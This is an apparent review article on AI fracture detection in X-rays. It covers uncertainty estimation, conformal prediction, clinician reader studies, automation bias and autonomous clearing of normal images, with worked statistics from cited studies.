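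A model can be confident in its false alarms. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports that a model mistook normal growth plates for fractures with confidence scores above 0.73. Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain helps only if its uncertainty is higher on the images it gets wrong.

#### Detecting unfamiliar images

Software can decide when to abstain by measuring how much a new image differs from the training images. It stores the network's internal numbers for each training image, calculates the same numbers for the new image, and measures the distance to the closest training images. If that distance is greater than it is for, say, 99% of ordinary images, the software gives no answer.

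Such checks can work for the wrong body part or a badly exposed X-ray. They are much less suited to a rare fracture, because an X-ray with an unusual crack is nearly identical to one without it. Li and colleagues cite research showing that the checks can also miss a harmful change in the mix of patients, because each image still looks normal on its own. The DeepWrist team's warning sign likewise barely separated difficult wrists from ordinary ones.

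Checks for unfamiliar images need direct testing, even when those images differ greatly from the ones the model was trained on. When Iyer and colleagues tested their fracture model on a collection that included unfamiliar body parts, its AUC was 0.652. They argue that their system's checks would send such images to a clinician, but they don't report how often this happened.

#### Conformal prediction

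Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right answer. This rate is called coverage. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* (Cina, Monzon and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to MRI scans of the lower back. The model graded the narrowing of the spinal canal as normal, mild, moderate or severe.

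Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 19 scans with known grades that the model did not train on.

1. For each scan, the hospital calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the correct grade got a low probability.
2. It sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as the limit. Say that this is 0.70.
3. For a new scan, it keeps every grade with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every grade with a probability of at least 30%.

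If the model gives a new scan probabilities of 50% for normal, 35% for mild, 10% for moderate and 5% for severe, the set is "normal or mild". The guarantee holds because the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the other 19, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being one of the lowest 18. This requires the new scan to come from the same mix of patients and equipment as the 19.

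That requirement is often unmet in practice. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found that coverage dropped below its target on tissue images from new hospitals. Recalculating the limit with 1,000 local images restored coverage, but each new hospital would need its own labelled set.

#### Why the average can fail a rare group

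The guarantee applies to all patients together, so high coverage in a large group can offset low coverage in a small one. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, coverage is 92% for a group with 95% of the patients and 62% for the other 5%. The average is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%, which meets a 90% guarantee.

Iyer and colleagues saw this pattern in fractures. Their sets contained the right answer for 103 of 112 test images (92.0%). Five of the nine failures were transverse fractures and three were oblique, so coverage was 71% for transverse fractures and 82% for oblique ones, compared with 100% for five of the other six categories. When the model's first choice was wrong, the set included the right answer for only three of 12 images, although Iyer and colleagues write that this happens often. Transverse and oblique fractures were not rare in the test, so their similarity to each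 other is a better explanation for the failures than a lack of examples.

In the spine study, two standard versions of the method were set to 85% coverage but reached only 71% and 69% for moderate narrowing. Cina and colleagues then calculated a separate limit for each grade, which brought coverage to about 85% for all four grades. But the sets of possible grades contained an average of 2.1 grades, so many patients got an answer such as "mild or moderate". Coverage was still only 77% at the lowest level of the spine, because separate limits for each grade don't guarantee coverage at each level.

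Separate limits are hardest to calculate for the groups that most need them. For 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine cases with known answers. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every possible answer is included. Even with nine, the true coverage depends heavily on which cases are used, and it would be below 72% about one time in 20. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, found that its corrections failed for the rarest high-risk groups, which had fewer than 20 such cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a way to improve coverage in subgroups without knowing which patients belong to them, but tested it on hospital data that did not focus on bones or joints.

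#### When there are only two answers

Prediction sets can tell readers little when a tool answers a yes-or-no question, as most fracture tools do. The set is "fracture", "no fracture" or both, and "both" amounts to abstaining. Because "both" always includes the right answer, a model can easily meet its coverage target by abstaining often. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a model could reach 90% coverage by answering "both" for 90% of patients and giving a wrong answer for the other 10%.

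The knee model built by Alkhatatbeh and colleagues shows a milder form of this problem. For 1,000 knees, its results for cartilage damage would be roughly as follows, assuming that every set contained at least one answer:

| | 90% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Knees with both answers, left to a clinician | 620 | 330 |
| Knees with a single answer | 380 | 670 |
| Single answers that are wrong | 100 (26%) | 200 (30%) |

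Even with 90% coverage, only about three out of four single answers would be right. This task is hard because an X-ray doesn't show cartilage directly. A more accurate model would abstain less and make fewer errors.

Iyer and colleagues used their sets and a check by a second AI model to decide which X-rays needed a clinician. The system referred 15 of the 112 images and confirmed the other 97 automatically. The model had made ten errors. By the paper's figures, four were among the referred images and six were among the confirmed ones.

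Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different method for this purpose. It sets a confidence limit and guarantees, with a chosen probability, the accuracy of answers above that limit. On the tissue images, it needed far more than 1,000 labelled examples to work well. The guarantee also applies only to average accuracy across all the images the model answers, so a rare fracture that regularly gets a confident "no" could still go unnoticed.

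## Clinicians reading with a model's help

A doctor and a model can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the doctor can tell whose answer to trust. When the question is whether a bone is broken, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The doctor makes the final decision, so the pair does better than the doctor alone when the doctor accepts a correction, and worse when the doctor abandons a right answer.

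Suppose a doctor gets 85 of 100 X-rays right alone, then reads them with one of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 76 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 9 |
| Only the model right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Model alone | 85 | 79 |
| Doctor with the model | 90 | 81 |

With model A, the doctor keeps eight of the ten right answers that the model contradicts and accepts seven of its ten corrections, which gives 75 + 8 + 7 = 90. With model B, the doctor accepts the model's answer in two-thirds of all disagreements, whoever is right. The doctor therefore keeps three of nine right answers and gains two corrections, for a total of 76 + 3 + 2 = 81, four fewer than the doctor gets alone. Model B also makes most of the same mistakes as the doctor, so even perfect judgement would bring the total only to 88, compared with 95 for model A.

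In *ECR: AI can help radiologists detect more fractures*, Morton describes a study in which two radiology residents detected 84.8% of fractures without the software and 91.3% with it. The software alone detected 86.7%. It wrongly marked a fracture on about 15% of the X-rays that had none, but the residents' specificity stayed at 97%, so they must have rejected most of its false alarms. They changed 35 diagnoses after seeing its output, and 31 of the changes were right. The senior radiologist in the study had also seen the output, which may have biased the results in the software's favour.

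### Average benefit in reader studies

The newest meta-analysis, by Qin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced fracture detection on radiographs with AI assistance for clinicians*, pooled 26 studies with 9,218 X-rays and almost 125,000 readings:

| | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77% (72% to 81%) | 87% (83% to 90%) |
| Specificity | 88% (85% to 90%) | 92% (89% to 94%) |
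| AUC | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, which is good evidence of a real benefit. If the software had only made readers more willing to report a fracture, sensitivity would have risen but specificity would have fallen.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Qin and colleagues rated eight of the studies at high risk of bias, mostly because of how those studies chose their patients. In 11 studies, exactly half of the X-rays showed a fracture. Practice may also explain part of the gain in studies where clinicians read first without the model's help and then with it.

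Qin and colleagues considered only one study to have the best design for avoiding this problem. Its 15 readers read half of the images with RBfracture and half without, then swapped the halves after a break. By the extracted counts, their sensitivity rose from 72% to 80% and their specificity from 81% to 85%. The gain in sensitivity is slightly smaller than the pooled gain but still substantial. However, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* describes the study as associated with the manufacturer.

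The reference standard can also inflate the measured benefit of a model's help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect model. The model had learned from the labels of the same public collection that the test images came from. Scored against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help.

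A radiologist and two residents then graded the images again without seeing the labels, and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. If a model and the answer key share a mistake, a reader who copies the model gets credit for a wrong answer. Students don't represent doctors well, and the three graders often disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show how large this effect is in fracture studies. Ten of the 26 studies in the meta-analysis guarded against this problem by using clinical information such as CT, MRI or follow-up.

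### RBfracture at three hospitals

According to AuntMinnie, a reader study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 avoided an artificial mix of patients by including 500 consecutive patients from each of three university hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. All 1,500 were aged 21 or over and had a suspected limb fracture. The AI model RBfracture, used alone, had a sensitivity of 80% to 86% and a specificity of 93% to 96%, with no significant difference between the hospitals.

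Twelve junior and senior radiologists and emergency doctors, four from each hospital, then read their own hospital's 500 cases with and without the tool. With it, their sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points (p < 0.001), while specificity hardly changed (0.6 points, p = 0.34). The gain in sensitivity is close to the average in the meta-analysis, so an unrealistic share of fractures in the older studies probably doesn't explain most of the benefit.

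These overall figures don't show that the tool's own sensitivity for wrist and hand fractures was only 75% at one hospital, against more than 90% at the other two (p = 0.004). AuntMinnie gives the 75% as 105 of 140, but the 140 may not all be fractures, because the article also uses the hospitals' combined total of 500 patients as the denominator for both sensitivity and specificity. The correct denominators were probably smaller, which would make the 75% less precise than it looks.

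At that hospital, about a quarter of the patients with a wrist or hand fracture would have had no correct box on their X-rays. An average gain of 11 points across all readers and body parts can't show whether clinicians noticed those fractures anyway. The team thinks the tool may need adjusting for particular body parts, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection*, and now plans to test it before and after local calibration. Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues disclose that one of them sits on the advisory board of Radiobotics, the tool's maker.

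### Results in routine use

At Semmelweis University, Gurabi and colleagues compared radiologists' reports from two weeks in November 2023, before BoneView was available, with reports from February 2024, when radiologists could consult it if they wished. The table counts individual fractures:

| | November, no tool | February, optional tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 89.1% | 89.9% |
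| Radiologists' specificity | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| BoneView's sensitivity alone | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Fractures only BoneView detected | 63 | 57 |
| Fractures only the radiologists detected | 71 | 37 |

The radiologists' sensitivity did not change significantly (p = 0.615). In February they missed about 10% of 567 fractures, or 57, which is also the number that only BoneView detected. The software had therefore marked every fracture they missed. The radiologists, the software and the expert who set the reference standard may all have missed some of the same fractures, but the radiologists clearly had a large opportunity to improve.

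The hospital did not record when radiologists used BoneView, so nobody knows whether they rejected those 57 marks or never looked at them. Another weakness of the comparison is that the February fractures were probably easier to see, in which case the radiologists might have done slightly better that month even without help. BoneView's own sensitivity was almost six points higher in February. Gurabi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the software became more effective in routine use, but radiologists' use of the output can't change what the software detects.

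At an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, no radiologist works at night. Orthopaedic surgeons, who might need more help, read the X-rays, and a radiologist checks them the next morning. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) compared the fractures the surgeons missed in the five months before and after the hospital introduced BoneView in February 2025. They missed fractures in 16 of 13,813 patients before and 13 of 14,842 after.

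The rate fell by about a quarter, but the numbers are so small that the true effect could be anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to a rise of more than half. The missed fractures changed the treatment of nine patients in the first period and seven in the second, and none of them needed an operation. The surgeons were trauma specialists who treated mostly minor injuries, so there were few errors for the software to correct. In the second period, the morning radiologist also saw BoneView's marks, so both doctors might have missed a fracture it didn't mark, and that fracture would not have been counted.

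ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Pediatric Fracture Detection and Diagnostic Revisions* (2026) describes a children's emergency department where residents in paediatric surgery had a Milvue tool on alternating study days during out-of-hours shifts from April to September 2025. Two senior radiologists reviewed the X-rays the next day. The hospital recalled patients to correct the diagnosis after 35 of 405 examinations without the tool (8.6%) and 15 of 262 with it (5.7%). Corrections changed treatment after eight examinations without the tool and one with it.

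Neither difference was statistically significant. If the tool reduces recalls from 8.6% to 5.7%, a trial would need about 1,200 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Technical failures switched the tool off on about 16 days, and the researchers counted examinations on those days as readings without it. The result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit or none. The tool made no significant difference to the residents' confidence, how often they consulted a senior doctor, or how long children stayed in the department.

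### When the advice is wrong

A model's output can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, three residents in Leipzig read 1,672 examinations of children, making a diagnosis before they saw RBfracture's output. The output led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%, or roughly 69 corrections and 25 new errors per resident. Their sensitivity rose from 83.7% to 87.3% and their specificity from 90.7% to 92.4%.

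The residents' doubts gave them some protection. On a scale of 1 to 4, their average confidence was only 1.4 to 2.1 in cases where they later changed their minds. For two of the three, confidence fell significantly further after a change from right to wrong. A doctor who feels less sure after accepting the software's answer may therefore have good reason to look again.

#### Effects by experience

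Several experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, by giving readers incorrect advice. The most relevant is reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged X-rays of the arm and hand, first alone and then with the output of a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations.

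When the model was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified radiographers. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 and 4.3 points. Students reported changing their minds 33% of the time after seeing the model's diagnosis, compared with 19% for radiographers. These are rough estimates, because each participant received only three examinations and more than 40% used a phone. A model that is wrong so often may also lose influence, since average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups during the experiment.

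The participants saw a heatmap before the model's yes-or-no answer. On X-rays that showed an injury, their accuracy fell significantly after they saw the heatmap and recovered only when the answer appeared. So a heatmap, which is meant to help people check a model, can also mislead them.

Two experiments outside bone and joint imaging found larger effects. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some falsely flagged as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

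| Task | Least experienced group | Most experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Arm X-rays: accuracy before and after wrong advice | 59% to 49% | 69% to 64% |
| Brain scans: rated clear without and with a false alarm | 63% to 23% | 63% to 63% |
| Mammograms: correct ratings with right and wrong suggestions | 80% to 20% | 82% to 46% |

Experience reduced the effect in all three, but the very experienced mammogram readers still lost more than a third of their accuracy. By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older result from Povyakalo and colleagues, who found that computer prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the weakest mammogram readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six strongest. Strong readers make fewer errors for software to correct, and it can mislead them on more cases that they would otherwise have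 read correctly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Overruling the software also takes extra effort for a busy emergency doctor who must open another scan or call a colleague to do it.

#### Missing boxes and false alarms

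An AI tool's misses may do more harm than its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also paused slightly less often and more briefly on these images. On healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the false alarms did not mislead the readers overall.

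The experiment probably overstates the danger in ordinary practice, because the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers were experienced with mammograms but had little practice with such tools. Regular users might trust the software less after seeing it fail, or more after months of good results.

*Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* also suggests that clinicians can reject false alarms. The software alone had a specificity of only 73%, but the eight junior doctors who used it kept an average specificity of about 90% and missed 49% fewer fractures. This is probably partly because a box shows the doctor exactly where to look, which makes a false alarm quick to check. The doctor still has to search the whole image to notice a fracture that has no box. Beginners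 may lack the skill to check even a marked spot, as the inexperienced readers of the brain scans did.

A British study has ethical approval to measure these effects directly in clinicians reading wrist X-rays. According to its registration, *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays*, clinicians will record a diagnosis and their confidence, see the AI output in one of two formats, and confirm or revise their answer.

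### Model errors on rare cases

The danger of a missing box depends on how often the model misses that type of injury. Suppose that a correct box makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to report a fracture, and that the lack of a box makes them 30 points less likely to report one, about the same drop as in the mammogram study. Then

change in the doctors' sensitivity = (model's sensitivity × 10) − (model's miss rate × 30).

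If a model has a sensitivity of 90% for common fractures, doctors would gain 9 points from the fractures it detects and lose 3 from those it misses, a net gain of 6 points. The two effects cancel out at a sensitivity of 75%. One commercial tool detected only 58% of hip socket fractures, which would mean a gain of 5.8 points and a loss of 12.6, or a net loss of about 7. Doctors who reacted to the software in the same way for both kinds of fracture would therefore do better on average but worse on this uncommon injury.

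The 10 and the 30 are assumptions, and no study seems to have measured either for rare fractures. A box may help much more when the fracture is hard to see. In the scaphoid study that found BoneView weak on fractures needing CT, two readers' sensitivity still rose from 73% alone to 82% with BoneView or RBfracture, and their specificity stayed at 83%, according to the counts that Qin and colleagues extracted. So a model that misses many fractures can still help, if doctors keep searching where it has marked nothing.

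Experience may protect doctors less from a model's errors on rare injuries. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on cancers. The accuracy of advanced residents, who had completed a training period in breast imaging, stayed about the same. Practice with that kind of image seems to have protected them, but even a senior emergency doctor may have seen very few hip socket fractures. Trainees who always read with software might also get less of this practice, but the fracture studies did not test how well clinicians read after the software was taken away.

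Doctors' uncertainty could make the problem worse. The Leipzig residents mostly changed their minds when they were unsure, and doctors are likely to be unsure about an injury they seldom see. The software would then have the most influence where it has the fewest training examples. The first-year residents who read knee MRI, for instance, usually deferred to the model even on conditions where it performed poorly.

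The closest direct evidence on a rare disease is more encouraging. In a study by Pauling and colleagues, radiologists reading X-rays of children with brittle bones were not misled by most of the software's worst errors. But those radiologists had experience with children's X-rays, which many emergency doctors lack.

Besides ordinary patients, the Leipzig study, *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, included 25 children with an easily missed fracture of the radial condyle, on the outer side of the elbow, in which the pieces had moved less than 3 mm. RBfracture detected 17 of the 25 fractures (68%). The residents read only the ordinary patients' X-rays, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the eight that RBfracture missed.

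Sometimes the doctor and the software miss the same fracture. At Semmelweis this happened with about five of the 621 fractures in November, before radiologists could see BoneView's output. Gurabi and colleagues also describe a 41-year-old woman with lasting wrist pain and a small chip off the triquetrum, one of the carpal bones. The fracture was faintly visible on the side view but not reliably visible from the front. Neither the radiologist nor BoneView reported it, so sending only their disagreements for a second opinion would not have caught it.

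## Models reading without a clinician

A doctor who reads every X-ray can still notice a fracture that the software did not mark. With autonomous reading, no clinician checks the images of some patients, so developers usually limit it to the images that look most normal. The software scores how abnormal each examination looks. If the score is below a very low threshold, the software issues a normal report, or staff send the patient home. A clinician reads every other examination, including many normal ones.

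### Choosing the threshold

A Danish study of chest X-rays measured what happens when the threshold moves. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Louis Lind Plesner's team tested a commercial tool on 1,961 patients from four hospitals. Two chest radiologists classified 1,231 of the X-rays as abnormal and 730 as normal. The team then tried thresholds at which the tool would detect at least 98%, 99% or 99.9% of the abnormal ones. The strictest and loosest settings work out roughly as follows:

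| | Sensitivity of at least 99.9% | Sensitivity of at least 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 179 (24.5%) | 385 (52.7%) |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | at most 1 | at most 24 |
| Share of all X-rays that no radiologist would read | 9% | 21% |

The looser setting would spare radiologists from reading about 206 more normal X-rays, but it could miss up to 23 more abnormal ones, or up to one for every nine normal X-rays spared. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tool misses. It missed critical findings less often than the original radiology reports did, but its mistakes were more severe on average than the radiologists'. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account, and concludes that a tool that issues reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist.

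A very strict threshold also depends on very few images. In a sample of 1,231 abnormal X-rays, the one or two lowest-scoring images determine the 99.9% threshold, and another sample would have different images at the bottom. A threshold set at one hospital may also not suit another. The Adelaide hip model missed a quarter of the fractures at Stanford because its scores were lower there.

### A test on trauma X-rays

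A preprint from November 2025, *Retrospective Evaluation of an AI System to Classify Negative Musculoskeletal Trauma Radiographs*, tested the same design on injured bones and joints. The researchers sampled 2,962 examinations from more than 1,000 clinical sites in two countries. Medically trained staff classified each one, and another professional decided the cases where their answer differed from the original radiology report. The AI system labelled each examination positive, negative, or negative with very high confidence. Only the very confident negatives would count as cleared:

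| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 21 | 797 | 818 |
| Left to a clinician | 1,005 | 1,139 | 2,144 |
| Total | 1,026 | 1,936 | 2,962 |

The system cleared 21 of the 1,026 examinations that showed an injury, a false negative rate of 2.0%. Those 21 errors are 2.6% of the 818 examinations it cleared (95% interval 1.7% to 3.9%), so about one in 39 cleared patients had an injury. The 2.6% is the relevant figure for a patient who has just been told that the X-ray is clear. The abstract gives the 2.0%, and also 0.7%, which is the errors as a share of all examinations, including the 2,144 that the system did not clear.

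The 2.6% error rate among cleared patients depends on how common injuries are. In this sample, 35% of examinations showed an injury. If only 10% did, the error rate among cleared patients would fall to about 0.6%, or one in 180, although the system's false negative rate would still be 2.0%.

The researchers consider the system's performance equal to or better than the reported standard of care, but the comparison is less favourable than it sounds. Emergency departments miss an estimated 2% to 9% of fractures across all their patients, whereas the system's 2.0% counts only the 21 injuries it cleared. Clinicians would also miss some of the other 1,005. If they missed 5% of those, the total missed would be about 71, compared with about 51 if clinicians read every image and missed 5% of all the injuries. The gap would be smaller if clinicians would also have missed many of the 21, which is likely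 if those injuries were subtle.

The researchers report that most of the 21 errors would have had no clinical consequence if someone had made the correct diagnosis at routine follow-up the next day. This supports sending patients home before a radiologist has read the X-ray, but not dropping the radiologist's reading, which may be what corrects the diagnosis the next day.

They also report that none of the 818 examinations the system cleared was clearly high-risk, though the true rate could still be as high as one in 270. The system was looking for injuries, so an X-ray that showed a bone tumour but no injury would presumably have counted as correctly cleared. The abstract names neither the system nor its maker, so it doesn't show whether the people who judged the harm had a commercial interest in the result.

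The sample may have included very few rare injuries. An injury type that makes up 1% of injuries would account for about ten cases. Even if the system wrongly cleared none of them, its true error rate for that type could be as high as 26%. The overall error rate of 2.0% is also consistent with the system wrongly clearing all ten, since it made 21 such errors in total. A type that makes up 0.1% of injuries would account for about one case, and there is a 36% chance that the sample contained none.

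### Confident scores for unfamiliar findings

Models are often no less confident about unusual images, so clearing only the images they confidently call normal may not protect patients with unusual injuries. The tool in Plesner's study estimated a score for each of 85 abnormal findings, put the scores on a common scale, and used the highest as the overall score. If a patient had a disease that was not among the 85 and resembled none of them, the overall score might be 0.02, as it might be for a healthy chest, and the software would clear the image with high confidence. Smarturgences classified Paget's disease as normal for much the same reason.

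A fracture model with a single output is trained to treat every image without a fracture as negative, whatever else the image shows. It learns features that distinguish the fractures in its training set from everything else, so it can mistakenly give a low score to an injury with none of those features.

The design works best for an unusual fracture that partly resembles common ones. Its image will probably score in the middle of the range and go to a clinician. A stricter threshold catches more of these fractures, but it helps much less with an injury that the model doesn't respond to at all, because that image scores no higher than normal ones. In one example from the Danish study, the tool missed a faint new rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman at all three thresholds. The original radiology report had missed it too.

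### Evidence from chest X-rays

Most research on autonomous reading concerns chest X-rays. In an earlier study by Plesner's team, radiologists classified 429 X-rays as normal and the tool cleared 120 of them (28%), according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the examinations, because most patients had abnormal X-rays. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the share was 11.6% among outpatients.

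Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed this study and ten others. The counts they list give very different pictures of safety, depending on the measure:

| Setting | Share of X-rays cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
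| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Several sites in India | 99.8% | 33.3% | 0.10% |
| Preventive screening in Moscow | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

To judge such a tool, a hospital needs to know both what share of abnormal X-rays it misses and what share of the X-rays it clears are abnormal. The software used in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. Only 0.3% of all the X-rays there were abnormal, so a program that cleared everything would have been wrong about three in 1,000. The Danish tool missed less than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because it was used on sick people.

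Vasilev and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% (94.8% to 99.1%) and conclude that autonomous clearing of chest X-rays is ready for clinical practice. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and specificity varied so much that its interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%. In their headline result, software cleared 42.3% of X-rays on average. They call this average weighted, but it matches the plain average of the listed results, in which a set of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million.

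The Moscow result looks too good. Some of the reviewers ran that study, and their table shows no false alarms among the 260,058 X-rays that the software did not clear. That would mean 45% of people at a routine screening had an abnormal chest X-ray, but the review's introduction cites a range of 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the table counts as abnormal every X-ray the software did not clear. If 5% of all the X-rays were really abnormal, the 290 known misses would be 1.0% of the abnormal ones, not 0.1%.

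The Moscow team also proposes running two independent programs on each X-ray and deciding in the patient's favour when they disagree. The team expects this to eliminate clinically significant errors at little extra cost. That could happen only if the two programs never missed the same important finding, but programs trained on similar images may well both be poor at detecting the same rare disease.

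### Devices that may read alone in late 2026

Oxipit's ChestLink, the first autonomous X-ray product in Europe, received its CE mark, which shows conformity with European rules for medical devices, in 2022. It looks for 75 abnormalities and reports the X-ray as normal if it finds none. The mark covers the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that Oxipit wanted each new site to audit its existing images, then use the tool under supervision for a time. The company said that ChestLink had made no "clinically relevant" errors in its pilots. In April, the Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit.

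In September, the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for breast-screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others. European programmes read every mammogram twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* adds that the system sets a threshold for each site and tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, which should help with the kind of shift that affected the Adelaide model.

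ChestLink does not appear to have clearance in the United States. In November, Sectra (2026) said only that it planned to seek FDA clearance for selected applications. The FDA has allowed autonomous software for diabetic eye disease since 2018, but it does not seem to have cleared any device that reads X-rays or MRI scans without a clinician. In Britain, the company behold.ai said it had clearance in 2020 for software that diagnoses chest X-rays as normal, but as of 2022 regulators still required a radiologist to check every decision.

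No product for bones or joints seems to be authorised in any country to read images without a clinician. Oxipit sells its bone product as an aid to radiologists. In Britain, radiation regulations rule out using fracture software without human interpretation, according to *Consultation comments and responses* from NICE, which advises the English health service on new treatments and devices.

Whether a product may work without a clinician depends on its intended use, not its European risk class. NICE lists RBfracture and Milvue's TechCare Alert in class IIa, and its *Committee papers* put Qure.ai's fracture tool in class IIb, the same class as ChestLink. NICE assessed all three fracture tools as aids for a clinician. But according to ChestLink's European entry, as copied by Beudamed, no trained radiologist reports on the examinations ChestLink clears.

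#### Sending patients home in Norway

One Norwegian hospital group comes close to letting AI read fracture X-rays autonomously. A radiographer takes the X-ray and gets the AI result in about a minute. If the result is negative, the patient goes home unless the emergency doctor asks for a further consultation. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* reports that 8,500 of 35,000 patients went home this way, which saved 250 days of waiting, or about 42 minutes per patient.

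According to Antonopoulos in RSNA's daily bulletin, the group does not call this autonomous use because radiologists still sign off every examination later, as their schedules allow. They can therefore correct a missed fracture only after the patient has gone home. If 2.6% of the 8,500 had an injury, as in the trauma preprint, about 220 people would have gone home with one. The real number could be much lower or higher because the software and threshold may differ. The hospitals' own checks found that the tool performed close to a radiologist's level on some parts of the body and less well on others.

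### The case for autonomous reading

Supporters argue that the realistic alternative is often a late reading or one by someone with less training. In the British pathway that NICE describes, a nurse, another advanced practitioner or an emergency doctor interprets the X-ray first, and the radiology report may arrive after the patient has left. In the United States, outpatient waits for a reading more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a study cited by the imaging-software company Aidoc (2026).

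Assistive software does little to relieve this shortage, because radiologists still have to open every image. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which AI saved 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, or about 7.8 hours in total across 18,680 X-rays read by 11 radiologists. There was also little or no reduction in radiologists' total reading time at the Norwegian hospitals. Saving a lot of time would require radiologists to leave some images unread.

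A human reader may not always improve accuracy. At Semmelweis University, BoneView alone detected more fractures than radiologists who could consult it, and Gurabi and colleagues found both approaches equally accurate per patient (96.5%). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). His main example was breast screening, where most images are normal and a second test follows a suspicious result.

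### The case against it

The San Diego radiologist Mohammed Suhail replied that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients, according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. The chest X-ray studies don't support a claim that broad, at least when the software clears only the images it rates as normal with high confidence. The better objections mostly concern uncommon findings.

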